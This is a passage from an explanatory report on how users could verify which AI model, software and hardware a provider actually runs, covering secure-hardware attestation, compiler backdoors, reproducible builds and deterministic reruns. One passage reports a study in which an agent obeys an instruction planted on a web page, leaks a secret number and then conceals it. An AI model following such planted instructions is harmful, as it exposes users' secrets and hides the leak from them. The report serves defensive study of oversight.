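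### Whether any provider offers such proofs

No major provider has announced a service that sends customers a cryptographic proof with each answer. The AZB's *Anthropic Develops FlashProve to Verify the Identity of AI Models* and Playtech's *Anthropic dezvoltă FlashProve* (2026) report that Anthropic has no current plans to use FlashProve in its own services or at another laboratory. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact, according to Ticong. Users would also need every developer to publish a commitment for each model in an agreed place.

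Start-ups may make these proofs practical sooner. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* describes Attestable, an Israeli company founded in 2025 that wants to sell zero-knowledge verification of AI systems to companies and governments. Attestable says it has already made such proofs practical. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable's published results are alpha measurements on a single H100, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and that its method too converts the model's matrix multiplications to integers. A customer who wants evidence about a large model today will more likely get it from attestation by secure hardware, which costs far less but requires trusting the chipmaker.

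## Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator. It encrypts the program's memory with keys the operating system never holds, and it can sign a report of which software it loaded. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint data. Trusted computing also helps build nearly half the blocks on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

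Cloud companies adopted TEEs so that customers could rent a server without letting its owner read their data. Someone who doubts an AI provider needs evidence of what the provider is running. The same hardware can supply some evidence in a signed report, called an attestation, because the key that signs it traces back to the chip maker and not to the provider. Ammann had this kind of device in mind when she replied to Dickson.

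### How a chip reports what it has loaded

The main steps of attestation are similar on Intel's and AMD's server processors. In this example, an app on the user's computer connects to a server that runs a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

1. As the protected environment starts, the hardware hashes the first piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the next one, and so on. Each new hash is combined with the one before: m₁ = H(firmware), m₂ = H(m₁, operating system), m₃ = H(m₂, server program). The final value is called the measurement, and changing a single bit of any piece would change it.
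2. The server program creates a pair of encryption keys inside the TEE. The private key never leaves.
3. The app sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
4. The hardware puts the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the public key into a report and signs it. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the chip maker.
5. The app checks the report. Only if everything matches does it send the question, encrypted so that only the holder of the private key can read it.

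*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three of the app's checks: the signature traces back to the manufacturer, the measurement equals a trusted reference value, and the nonce is fresh. Without the nonce, a provider could save Monday's report, load other software on Tuesday and keep sending the old report.

The user also needs to check that the report is tied to the key that encrypts the connection. Otherwise, a provider could produce reports on a compliant machine and answer questions on another. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination of report and connection attested TLS, after the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A router outside the TEE can still send the encrypted question to any machine, but a machine without the private key can't read it, so the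 user gets no answer rather than one from the wrong model.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own attestation reports. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for NVIDIA's chips. Software inside the CPU's TEE sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report. The software checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificates, then compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values for that version of the driver and firmware. These values don't cover the model, so the GPU would pass this check with any weights in its memory.

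Attestation usually happens once, at start-up, and according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* it adds no delay to individual requests. Some services also link each answer to the attestation. 0G (2026), which sells access to open models such as GLM-5, says its servers create a key pair inside the TEE, include the public key in the attestation, and sign every response with the private key. A customer could keep a signed answer and show an auditor months later that it came from a machine with that attestation.

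### What the user compares the report with

A genuine report gives the user a measurement, which is a hash and is useful only if the user has a trusted value to compare it with. Users who have the source code can compile it and compute the measurement themselves if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file. Phala's *Private Inference* describes an app that runs the check on the customer's own computer and accepts only hashes the customer has chosen in advance. Most people would rely on a public log of approved releases, which reviewers can read on their behalf.

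A good log is append-only. Every entry feeds into one hash for the whole log, so anyone who has kept an earlier hash can tell if the operator deletes or edits an old entry. But the operator could still keep two logs, showing Alice one that lists release 12 and Bob one that also lists a special release made only for him. Each log would look complete to the person reading it, but the reviewers who read Alice's would never see Bob's release. Shiina and colleagues call this a split view. Readers, or independent witnesses acting for them, can detect it by comparing the logs' hashes.

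A log of software isn't enough for a user with a safety proof, who also has to compare the hash of the weights. Consider again the provider with a proof that model A never recommends more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day. The published hash of A's weights is c27d…, and the provider runs two servers:

| The app's check | Server 1 | Server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the signature lead to the chip maker? | Yes | Yes |
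| Is the nonce the one the app just sent? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the encryption key match the connection? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the measurement in the public log? | Yes, as release 12 | Yes, as release 13 |
| Does the measured software fix the weights? | Yes, it loads only c27d… | No, it loads any file in a certain folder |

Release 12 has the hash c27d… written into its settings, which are part of the measurement, and it will not start with any other weights. If the TEE works as intended, a user connected to server 1 knows that release 12 is running model A, and the limit of 4 grams applies.

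Release 13 lets the provider's engineers change models without publishing a new release. They put model B in the folder, and B recommends 6 grams. The report is the same as it would be with A in the folder, because the measurement doesn't include the weights. Every statement in the report is true, but this user can't tell from it which model is running. The provider could fix this by having the program hash the weights when it loads them and add the hash to the report.

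NVIDIA describes a related technique, in which a server receives the key that decrypts a model only after passing attestation. This protects the model's owner from whoever runs the server, but it doesn't protect users from the owner, who can encrypt a different model from the one promised.

The operator can also change the system prompt, sampling rule or safety filter without changing the attestation report if they are loaded from outside the measured software. Measuring the whole configuration would give the user the strongest evidence, but every small adjustment would then need a new log entry.

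### Private clouds at Apple, Google and Microsoft

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone's own chip. The phone sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in a public, append-only log. Apple left out of that software the remote-access tools that administrators normally use to get into a running server. It also publishes the software images for researchers to inspect, giving outsiders more to examine than most other services do.

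Researchers can use the log to study the software Apple says it runs, and an employee couldn't easily load other software in secret. But Apple also designs the servers' chips and writes the phone software that checks their reports, so a user who doesn't trust Apple has no separate chip maker to rely on.

Google launched Private AI Compute in 2025, similarly promising to process phone users' data where Google can't read it. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, objects that Google's assurances are difficult to verify because the code is closed and outsiders have no compiled program to inspect. A matching hash could show a user that the program hadn't changed, but not what it did.

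Microsoft's confidential inferencing service on Azure comes closer to what a user with a safety proof needs. Bicakci reports that it publishes an attestation policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. If the policy listed only one model version, a user could match it to a proof or test result that the provider had published for that version. If it listed several, the user would still need to know which one had answered.

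Smaller services also offer attestation. An Ars Technica report reposted on SoylentNews describes Confer, a chat assistant from Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the Signal messenger. Confer runs an open model on open-source software, and users can verify cryptographically that this software is in place. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* names Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp as another example.

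Most of these systems are designed to keep conversations secret, which hardly depends on which model is running. A provider could swap one model for another inside a sealed environment without leaking anyone's messages, so a service can keep all its privacy promises and still not tell users which weights produced their answers.

### Which frontier APIs offer attestation

On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of business customers had begun testing its Private Inference service. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted inside what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". The Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) describes the test as a closed alpha with no date for a wider launch.

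OpenAI has not published the technical implementation, according to IT之家's Chinese report on the same announcement, *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the measurement covers the weights and system prompt or only the software that keeps data private. OpenAI presents the service as a way to protect customers' data, so there is no particular reason to assume that the measurement covers the weights.

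Anthropic published a design for confidential inference in June 2025. *OpenPcc* calls it a high-level overview with no deployable implementation. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, now in beta, is a different kind of product. It stores a company's data in the company's own cloud account, under its own keys, and sends alerts about possible misuse directly to the company (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI测试私密推理功能*, 2026). This gives businesses more control over their records but provides no evidence of which model wrote an answer.

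In November 2026, Shiina and colleagues described Microsoft's service as already existing and the efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic as "underway". At the start of December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a generally available API that lets customers check an attestation of the weights. A customer who wants one today has to choose a specialist host, which usually means using an open model.

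Part of the delay may be practical. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, calls the field "an open area of exploration" in the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. He lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved difficulties. OpenAI also needs more confidential computing hardware. The head of the Private Inference project said when testing began that the company was acquiring capacity to expand.

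### What attestation costs

Running a model in a TEE can add little overhead on recent hardware. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with and without protection on the same machine, which had eight B200s, data-centre chips from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Schambach and colleagues had made a similar comparison on a single H200, from the generation before.

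| Hardware and task | Performance lost |
|---|---|
| One B200, with well-tuned software | under 1% |
| Four B200s, serving a model with 229 billion weights | about 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, serving the same model | about 3% |
| B200s, with standard software or unfavourable workloads | 30–40% |
| Eight B200s, training a model | 10–13% |
| One H200, serving a model with 8 billion weights | 35–63% |

The range is so wide because protection slows communication but barely affects the GPU's arithmetic. Every time the processor hands the GPU a piece of work, it has to send the instruction through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that this lengthened each handover from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. A test program that made about 181 handovers to produce each set of tokens took 2.6 milliseconds per set without protection and 6.4 with it. When they bundled the handovers into one, the times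 were 2.50 and 2.59 milliseconds, a difference of only 4%.

This probably explains much of the loss on the H200. A small model finishes each step quickly, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the time, and Schambach and colleagues saw the loss shrink as they processed more requests together. Splitting a model across several GPUs adds further overhead, because the data passing between them must also be encrypted.

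Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and both their company and NVIDIA would benefit from low overhead figures. NVIDIA reports up to 98% of normal performance. Asad and Grunseid describe their measurements in enough detail for others to repeat them, and they include the unflattering results. They did not measure the overhead of attestation itself or test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

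Even the worst figure in the table is small compared with the overhead of cryptographic proofs. A service that needs 100 GPUs would need about three more for attestation at a 3% loss, but about 7,200 more to prove every answer at FlashProve's factor of 72. A provider might object to attestation for other reasons, but overhead would be a weak objection for a large model on well-tuned Blackwell hardware.

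### Attested safety tests and guardrails

A TEE can also produce evidence about a safety test. In the attestable audits that Schnabl and colleagues proposed in 2025, the evaluator runs a safety benchmark inside a TEE. Outsiders can then verify that a particular model was run on a particular benchmark and that nobody altered the scores, without trusting the evaluator's staff or computers.

The attested test links a score to a particular model. To rely on that score, a user needs a second attestation, from the server that answers the user's question, with the same hash of the weights. The shared hash links the two reports, just as a shared commitment links a safety proof to a response proof. If the server's report leaves out the weights, as server 2's did, the score could belong to a different model.

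Bicakci proposes a similar record for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. For each application, the agency would sign hashes of the original document and of the cleaned-up text given to the model, a measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the score. An appeal board could use the record to check that the agency had applied the declared rules to the unaltered application, but not that the score was fair. The rules would stay secret from applicants who might try to exploit them.

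Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, attest a safety filter instead of a model. Their setting is an online agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, whose developer claims to run a public guardrail but wants to keep the rest of the agent private. It works like this:

1. The developer puts the guardrail inside an open-source wrapper program, and the TEE measures the wrapper.
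2. The wrapper then loads the private agent and passes all its inputs and outputs through the guardrail.
3. For each answer, the TEE signs a report with the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and response.
4. The user compares the measurement with that of the public wrapper, and recomputes the hash from the conversation.

The attestation report ties the guardrail's code to one request and one response. In simulated attacks, the check detected every change to the guardrail's code, the report or the response. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. The agent and its guardrail ran 25–38% slower than without the trusted execution environment (TEE), and renting a suitable machine from Amazon cost about 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

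Neither the agent nor the models it calls are measured. Jin and colleagues used GPT-5.1 through an outside API, and even the guardrail sent its text to an outside service that ran Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe content. The wrapper can prove that it contacted the genuine service, but not which weights the service used. Allen and colleagues make the same point about a weather forecast. A trusted computer can show which website the forecast came from, but not that it is right. The user therefore has the original problem with two other providers instead of with the agent's developer.

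A valid proof can also accompany a harmful answer. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe text. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and design an agent to evade it. Jin and colleagues conclude that nobody should advertise proof of a guardrail as proof of safety. They recommend that the wrapper accept only prompts from the developer, not executable code, which might bypass the guardrail from inside.

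Attested software may also act against its user's wishes. Shiina and colleagues gave an agent in a TEE a secret reference number, told it not to share the number, and then asked it for a café's opening hours. The agent followed an instruction on the café's web page to send the number to another address, then replied with only the opening hours. An attestation would still have been valid, because the approved software was running. Shiina and colleagues' own system logs the contents and recipient of every disclosure before the data leaves, so the user could find out about the leak afterwards.

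### Trusting the chip and whoever holds it

An attestation report is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. The chip maker certifies the signing keys, so it could help someone forge reports for any software by certifying a key held outside a genuine chip. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell to thousands of customers and would risk a great deal by helping one AI company cheat. The assurance is weaker when an AI provider makes its own chips, because the same company controls both the system being checked and the evidence about it.

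Users also rely on the chip's firmware, the low-level software that manages the TEE. A flaw in the firmware could let an attacker alter a program after the hardware has measured it, so an app should reject reports from firmware with known flaws. Bicakci notes that the strength of the evidence depends partly on how current the reference values are.

Even sound firmware measures software only as it loads. Schambach and colleagues point out that in a common cloud set-up, an administrator can open a command line inside the protected machine with full privileges, which would not change the measurement. To keep the administrator from reading customers' data, their system gives decryption keys only to the attested application and disables the tools for copying the application's memory. A user who worries about model substitution would want a reviewer to confirm that the approved release doesn't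 allow administrators this kind of access.

Attestation works better against mistakes. In Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025, some requests went to servers set up for a different context window. If the measurement had included that setting, a user's app could have refused the connection. Attestation would not have helped with the compiler bug if Anthropic had approved the faulty compiled program as an ordinary release, because the report would have matched the log while the model produced the wrong tokens.

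The most serious problem for Dickson's user is that the provider may have the machine in its own building. In 2025 researchers with physical access to servers broke the protections of several widely used TEEs. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

That is a reasonable position for a cloud customer who mainly fears hackers, other tenants or a careless administrator, but it is much less reassuring when the suspect is the provider, which owns the hardware. A provider that extracted the signing key from a single machine could sign reports for software it had never run, and keep doing so until the chip maker found out and revoked the key. This would take expertise and deliberate fraud, and the employees involved might talk, so a provider seems unlikely to do it just to save money by running a cheaper model. A company or government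 with more at stake might think it worthwhile.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reaches a similar judgement about a wider set of twenty ways to monitor or control AI systems while they run. Ansari rates fifteen as dependent on technology that major providers already use commercially, but that rating assumes a cooperative company. Ansari considers none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

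Cheating would be harder if the provider did not control the hardware. The agent developers in the guardrail study rent their machines from Amazon, whose system measures the software and signs the reports, so a developer would need Amazon's help to forge one. An AI company could also serve its model from a data centre that belongs to someone else. If the provider keeps the machines, tamper-evident enclosures might show that someone had opened them, but a party other than the provider would have to seal the enclosures and come back to check the seals.

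## Tying source code to the running program

An attestation report can give a user the hash of the program that a server loaded. That hash is of machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out, but people who want to know whether a program is safe usually read its source code, which a compiler turns into machine code. Dickson's step 5 lists the compiler and other build tools among the things that someone would have to inspect continuously, because a fault or backdoor in any of them could make the running program differ from the source.

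### From a line of source to the chip

Take the small program that blocks any recommendation above 4 grams of paracetamol. Its source might include this line:

```
if dose > 4:  block the answer
```

A proof about the source can show that no dose above 4 grams gets through, but only if several later steps go as expected.

1. The compiler turns the line into machine instructions that compare two numbers and jump to the blocking code if the dose is larger. The proof assumes that ">" means the same to the compiler as it does in the proof.
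2. A linker joins the result to libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. One of them might turn the text "6" into the number 6. The proof assumes that the library does this correctly.
3. The operating system loads the finished file into memory and starts it. The proof assumes that this is the file the compiler and linker produced, and that no other program alters it in memory.
4. The model that writes the answers runs as a series of GPU kernels, small programs for the graphics processor. (They have nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.) A proof about the model assumes that each one computes the right function.
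5. The chips carry out the instructions. The proof assumes that they work as their documentation describes.

Compilers often violate the first of these assumptions. Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), cite a study that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. One of these compilers, CompCert, has a correctness proof, but all five of its defects were in a part the proof didn't cover. One of the three Claude bugs of 2025 also came from a compiler, so someone who read only Anthropic's serving code could easily have missed it.

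### A backdoor that is in no source file

Those defects were accidents. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how a programmer could corrupt a compiler deliberately and leave no trace in any source code.

Compilers are often written in the language they compile, so developers use each version to compile the next. Thompson began with a harmless consequence of this. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. Someone first has to put the number 11 in the compiler's source. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the 11 with \v, because the new compiler already turns \v into 11. After that, the number is in every compiled version but not in the source.

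A backdoor can persist in the same way. When Thompson's corrupted compiler compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that worked for every account. When it compiled a C compiler, it added the code that made both of these changes. Thompson could then delete that code from the compiler's source. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the corrupted compiler would get another corrupted compiler.

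Ken Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He could also have put his backdoor in an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, and he thought it would be harder to find at lower levels.

A provider could therefore publish correct source code for the dose filter, and experts could read every line, yet the compiled filter could still let some doses of 6 grams through. A provider that only wanted to save money would have much easier ways to cheat. An outsider who corrupted a widely used compiler might be a more realistic danger, since the provider wouldn't know.

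### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for this attack from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It needs the suspect compiler's source code and a second, unrelated compiler. In the simplest case, the developers of the suspect compiler built it with a copy of itself, and the test goes like this:

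1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the new file with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The file from step 1 won't match the suspect compiler, because two compilers rarely choose the same instructions. But it came from the same source, so it should *behave* like an honest copy of the suspect compiler. Compilers that behave alike produce the same file from the same source, so the file from step 2 should be identical to an honest copy. Thompson's backdoor would be in the suspect compiler but not in the new file, so comparing the two would expose it.

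Wheeler formally proved that a match means the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. He demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and in everyday use, and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

The proof holds only if the unrelated compiler has no backdoor that affects the test and interprets the programming language as the suspect compiler's source requires. The unrelated compiler can be slow or have bugs that don't affect the test. The suspect compiler must always produce the same output from the same input, and the testers need a trustworthy computer to run everything on. An attacker who had corrupted both compilers could still escape detection, so testers can repeat the process with a third or fourth compiler.

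A match also doesn't rule out a backdoor in the source, so someone still has to read it, but that is far easier than reading machine code. Outsiders can't run the test on a closed compiler, because both compilations need its source.

### Reproducible builds

Even with an honest compiler, a provider could publish one version of its source and compile another. Reproducible builds let other people check for this if they use the same source and toolchain. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026), the Linux distributions Debian, Tails and NixOS have put a lot of work into reproducible builds because an attacker who broke into a build server could otherwise add code that isn't in the published source.

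For the dose filter, the provider might publish the source of release 12 and announce 7e41… as the hash of the compiled file. A university, a rival company and a volunteer each compile the source on their own computers. If all three get 7e41…, a user who trusts any one of them can accept that the file came from that source. The user's app can then look for 7e41… in the server's attestation report. If the volunteer gets a different hash, somebody has to find out why.

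If all three builders used the same corrupted compiler, they would all produce the same corrupted file. Reproducible builds therefore can't detect Thompson's backdoor by themselves, so Wheeler's test is a useful addition.

Builds often fail to match for ordinary reasons. A program that stores the time of compilation gets a new hash every time someone builds it. Wheeler recommends rebuilding a compiler the way it was originally built before starting the double-compiling test, and found that the result often differed from the original file. One reason was that many organisations don't record everything that went into the original build.

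These methods weaken the part of Dickson's step 5 that concerns the toolchain. Testers can check a compiler once per version and a program once per release. A matching hash then identifies the same file on any server, so nobody has to watch the toolchain continuously. But somebody outside the company needs the source code, which AI companies usually keep secret.

### How far the seL4 proof reaches

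Researchers have extended a proof from source code to machine code for one small program, the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is a very small version of the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, while a mainstream operating system has tens of millions of lines. The core proof shows that the C code does exactly what its specification describes. The original proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). Other proofs show that the specification enforces security properties, such as preventing one program from changing another's data without permission.

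When the seL4 team completed the core proof in 2009, it assumed a correct compiler. Verifying the compiler would have been a huge task, since GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines. Sewell and colleagues checked its output for this one program instead:

1. They started from the mathematical description of the C code that the existing proof used.
2. They translated the compiled file, 11,736 instructions long, back into mathematical functions. This relied on a detailed model of what each instruction does on an ARM processor.
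3. They converted both versions into graphs of simple steps, and used automated solvers to prove that the compiled version does only what the C version allows.

If GCC had misread a line or added a secret password to one of these functions, the last step would have failed. The method needed no changes to GCC, but the full proof required a lower optimisation level than seL4 normally uses, which reduced speed by 15–20%. The result also depends on the solvers and the processor model, so some trust moves from the compiler to the tools that check its output.

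seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains unproved. The ARM version has about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and controlling hardware. Another 1,200 lines or so run at start-up, before the point where the proof begins. The hardware has to work as the model predicts, with nobody having tampered with it. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing, for example when an operation takes longer for one password than for another.

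The project's experience suggests that the risk lies in these assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that since 2009 nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code, but people have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. This is the project's own account, but it includes the failures as well as the successes.

Each proof also applies only to certain versions of seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists a proof of the compiled code for just one version, which runs on the Sabre Lite, an ARM board. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced the same result for a 64-bit RISC-V processor, but the list doesn't include it. No listed version has verified start-up code, and the proofs cover only a single processor core. An AI server has many cores and several GPUs that write directly to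 memory, so the existing proofs would not cover seL4 on such a machine.

### Why AI serving software is harder

One difficulty is the specification's size. Heiser estimates that verification effort grows with the square of that size, so a specification ten times as long as seL4's would take about 100 times the work of the original seL4 proof, or 1,100 person-years. AI may make this estimate obsolete, since Anthropic's agents wrote 13 million lines of formal proof in 11 days.

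Much of a model's arithmetic runs through libraries from the chip maker. NVIDIA supplies its matrix multiplication library, cuBLAS, as compiled code without the source. An auditor can hash the file but can't read the source or rebuild the library from it, so a proof about the serving program has to assume the library is correct. Providers could use open alternatives if they accept some loss of speed. Thinking Machines wrote a replacement for matrix multiplication in the open-source language Triton, and with little optimisation it reached about 80% of cuBLAS's performance.

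The software also chooses GPU kernels while it runs. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, explain how this can change a sum of four numbers. If only one request needs the sum, the GPU may split it between two of its processing units and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work to keep both units busy, so each sum stays on one unit, which adds the numbers from left to right. If the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and the computer keeps three significant digits, the results are:

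- split between two units: (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8, stored as 1010;
- on one unit: 1000 + 4 is stored as 1000, and the same happens with each further 4, so the result is 1000.

A proof about the exact output would have to cover both methods, or the provider would have to fix one of them.

Frequent updates are another obstacle. Independent builders can recompile each release automatically, but reviewers have to read the changes, and someone has to repair any proof that the changes break. The seL4 Foundation says that verifying seL4 still takes longer than developing it. A provider that changed its serving software every week could easily release a version before finishing its proofs, and the user would then have an attested hash for software that nobody had yet verified.

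The weights can't be rebuilt like a program, because training combines huge amounts of data with random numbers and the rounding of particular chips. Hatta points out that even a developer who published all the ingredients couldn't guarantee that someone else would get bit-identical weights. Researchers have made progress with smaller models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two runs of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good answers, that gave identical results for a model with 8 billion weights. Repeating a frontier model's full training would be far too expensive for most auditors.

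A user with a proof about the finished weights doesn't need to know how they were produced. A hash of the weights file is enough to identify them. Rebuilding the weights matters for claims about training, such as a promise that nobody slipped harmful examples into the data.

### Making a model repeat itself exactly

Researchers have found several ways to stop other customers' requests from changing an answer. In the 1,000 runs by Thinking Machines, which asked about the physicist Richard Feynman, the answers were identical for 102 tokens. Then 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but everything after that point could differ. Rewritten GPU kernels, called batch-invariant kernels, removed this variation.

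LMSYS built these kernels into SGLang, a widely used serving program, as a deterministic mode. In one test with 50 trials, ordinary serving gave up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode gave one. With the two fastest versions of the software, jobs took 24–46% longer in deterministic mode, or 34% on average. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging.

The slowdown can be much larger on large models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels reduced the number of tokens a server produced per second by up to 74%. For a batch of 32 requests, one step of generation took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4. With their own system, CoRun, it took 32.6 milliseconds. Most ordinary kernels add in the same order as long as the batch size stays the same, so CoRun processes each prompt on its own, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests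 while the model writes its answers. Zhao and colleagues prove that an answer then doesn't depend on who else is using the server.

*BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch. In its tests on five models and three hardware platforms, with batches of up to 16, repeated requests always gave exactly the same output.

A provider might offer repeatable answers only to customers who ask for them, but that can slow down everyone else. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%. According to Hatta, the LLM-42 project proposes generating text normally, then checking it and redoing any part that differs from the repeatable version. The amount of extra computation would then depend on how many customers wanted repeatable answers.

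### Checking an answer by running it again

The statistical tests needed dozens or hundreds of answers because the claimed model's own answers to the same request vary. If they were always identical, an auditor could rerun one request and compare the texts. One long answer would usually be enough to detect a substitute, because even a similar model would rarely match it token for token.

The auditor would need a copy of the weights, the hidden prompt and the sampling settings. At temperatures above 0, the random choices also have to be repeatable. SGLang's deterministic mode allows this by letting each request include a seed, a number that fixes those choices. The auditor would also have to use the same type of chip, software version and division of the model between GPUs as the provider, because Zhao and colleagues don't promise identical answers if any of these changes. An honest provider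 could therefore fail the comparison after a routine update if it forgot to tell the auditor.

Most users of closed models couldn't rerun a conversation themselves, but they could give one to an auditor to check. Rerunning it would take about as much computation as producing it did, while a FlashProve proof would take 72 times as much. A match would show that the claimed configuration gives this answer, whichever machine produced it. Hatta suggests that independent organisations rerun open models and publish hashes of the results.

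The evidence for each layer would come from different people:

| Layer | Evidence that would bind it | Who could hold the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A review or proof that gives the hash of the source | Auditors, or anyone if the source is public |
| Compiler | A match from diverse double-compiling | Anyone with the compiler's source and a second compiler |
| Compiled serving program | Matching hashes from independent builders, or a proof about the machine code | Builders with access to the source |
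| Vendor libraries and GPU kernels | Hashes of the files, rules for choosing between kernels, and source code to rebuild them from | The chip maker for closed source; auditors for the hashes and rules |
| Weights | The same hash or commitment as in the safety proof | The provider and its auditors, or anyone for an open model |
| Hidden prompt, sampling rule and filters | A hash of the settings in the attestation report | The provider and its auditors; users can compare the hash |
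| Software loaded on the server | An attestation report | The user's app |
| Chips and start-up code | Physical inspection, and a measurement of the start-up code | Inspectors and the chip maker |
| One response | An exact rerun or a cryptographic proof | An auditor with the weights for a rerun; the user for a proof |

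## Inspecting the hardware, and why one inspection is not enough

Attestation reports and server logs come from machines in the provider's own building, where the provider has plenty of time and privacy to tamper with them. Somebody may therefore have to go and look. To back up a safety proof for remote users, an inspector would have to establish four things:

1. The chips match their design and contain no hidden circuits.
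2. The machines that the provider declares run the software and weights that it declares.
3. Users' requests go to those machines.
4. No undeclared copy of the model serves other people.

A user who asks about paracetamol needs only the first three. The fourth matters for rules that protect everyone, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen, because a second copy without the filter would defeat the rule even if the first copy always applied it.

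Most of the detailed thinking about these checks comes from people planning treaties between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American think tank RAND, assumes that a chip designer, a cloud company and their government might all conspire to fool the inspector. A method that withstood such a conspiracy would also catch a company cutting costs, though it might be far more than the company's customers need.

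### Looking inside a chip

An inspector can learn a few things from a chip without damaging it. Comparing its speed with that of a known chip would show roughly whether it performs as its maker claims, and the inspector can determine its clock speed from its electromagnetic emissions. The inspector can also run the same program on chips from different suppliers and compare the results. These tests would not reveal a circuit that does nothing until it receives one particular input, because the inspector would have to guess that input.

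Finding such a circuit means destroying the chip. Technicians strip away its layers one at a time, scan each with an electron microscope, reconstruct the chip's full circuitry and compare it with the design. A modern chip can have 100 layers, with details a few nanometres across. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, or by scanning only the part that handles security.

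Inspectors can take apart only a sample of the chips. Suppose they choose 300 at random from 100,000. If 1% of the chips contain a hidden circuit, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten chips do, the chance is 3%. At $30,000 per chip, a 2023 price for NVIDIA's H100, destroying the sample would cost $9 million.

Inspection under a microscope can also miss a backdoor. Cankaya describes one such backdoor in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers made it by changing the doping, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no components and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. Cankaya concludes that rival states should never rely on each other's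 chips, even after inspecting them.

A commercial auditor has an easier job. If the auditor trusts NVIDIA, it only needs to check whether the provider has altered the chips since delivery. Altering thousands of chips unnoticed would be hard, but a provider that wants to forge attestation reports may need to break into only one.

### Why a check expires

Suppose an inspector visits every 90 days and the provider updates its serving software every 14 days. During one visit, the inspector confirms that the servers are running release 12 and issues a certificate. Even if the provider installed release 12 that morning, release 13 replaces it 14 days later, and for the remaining 76 days users have a certificate for software that is no longer running. The certificate therefore matches the running software for at most about 16% of the time.

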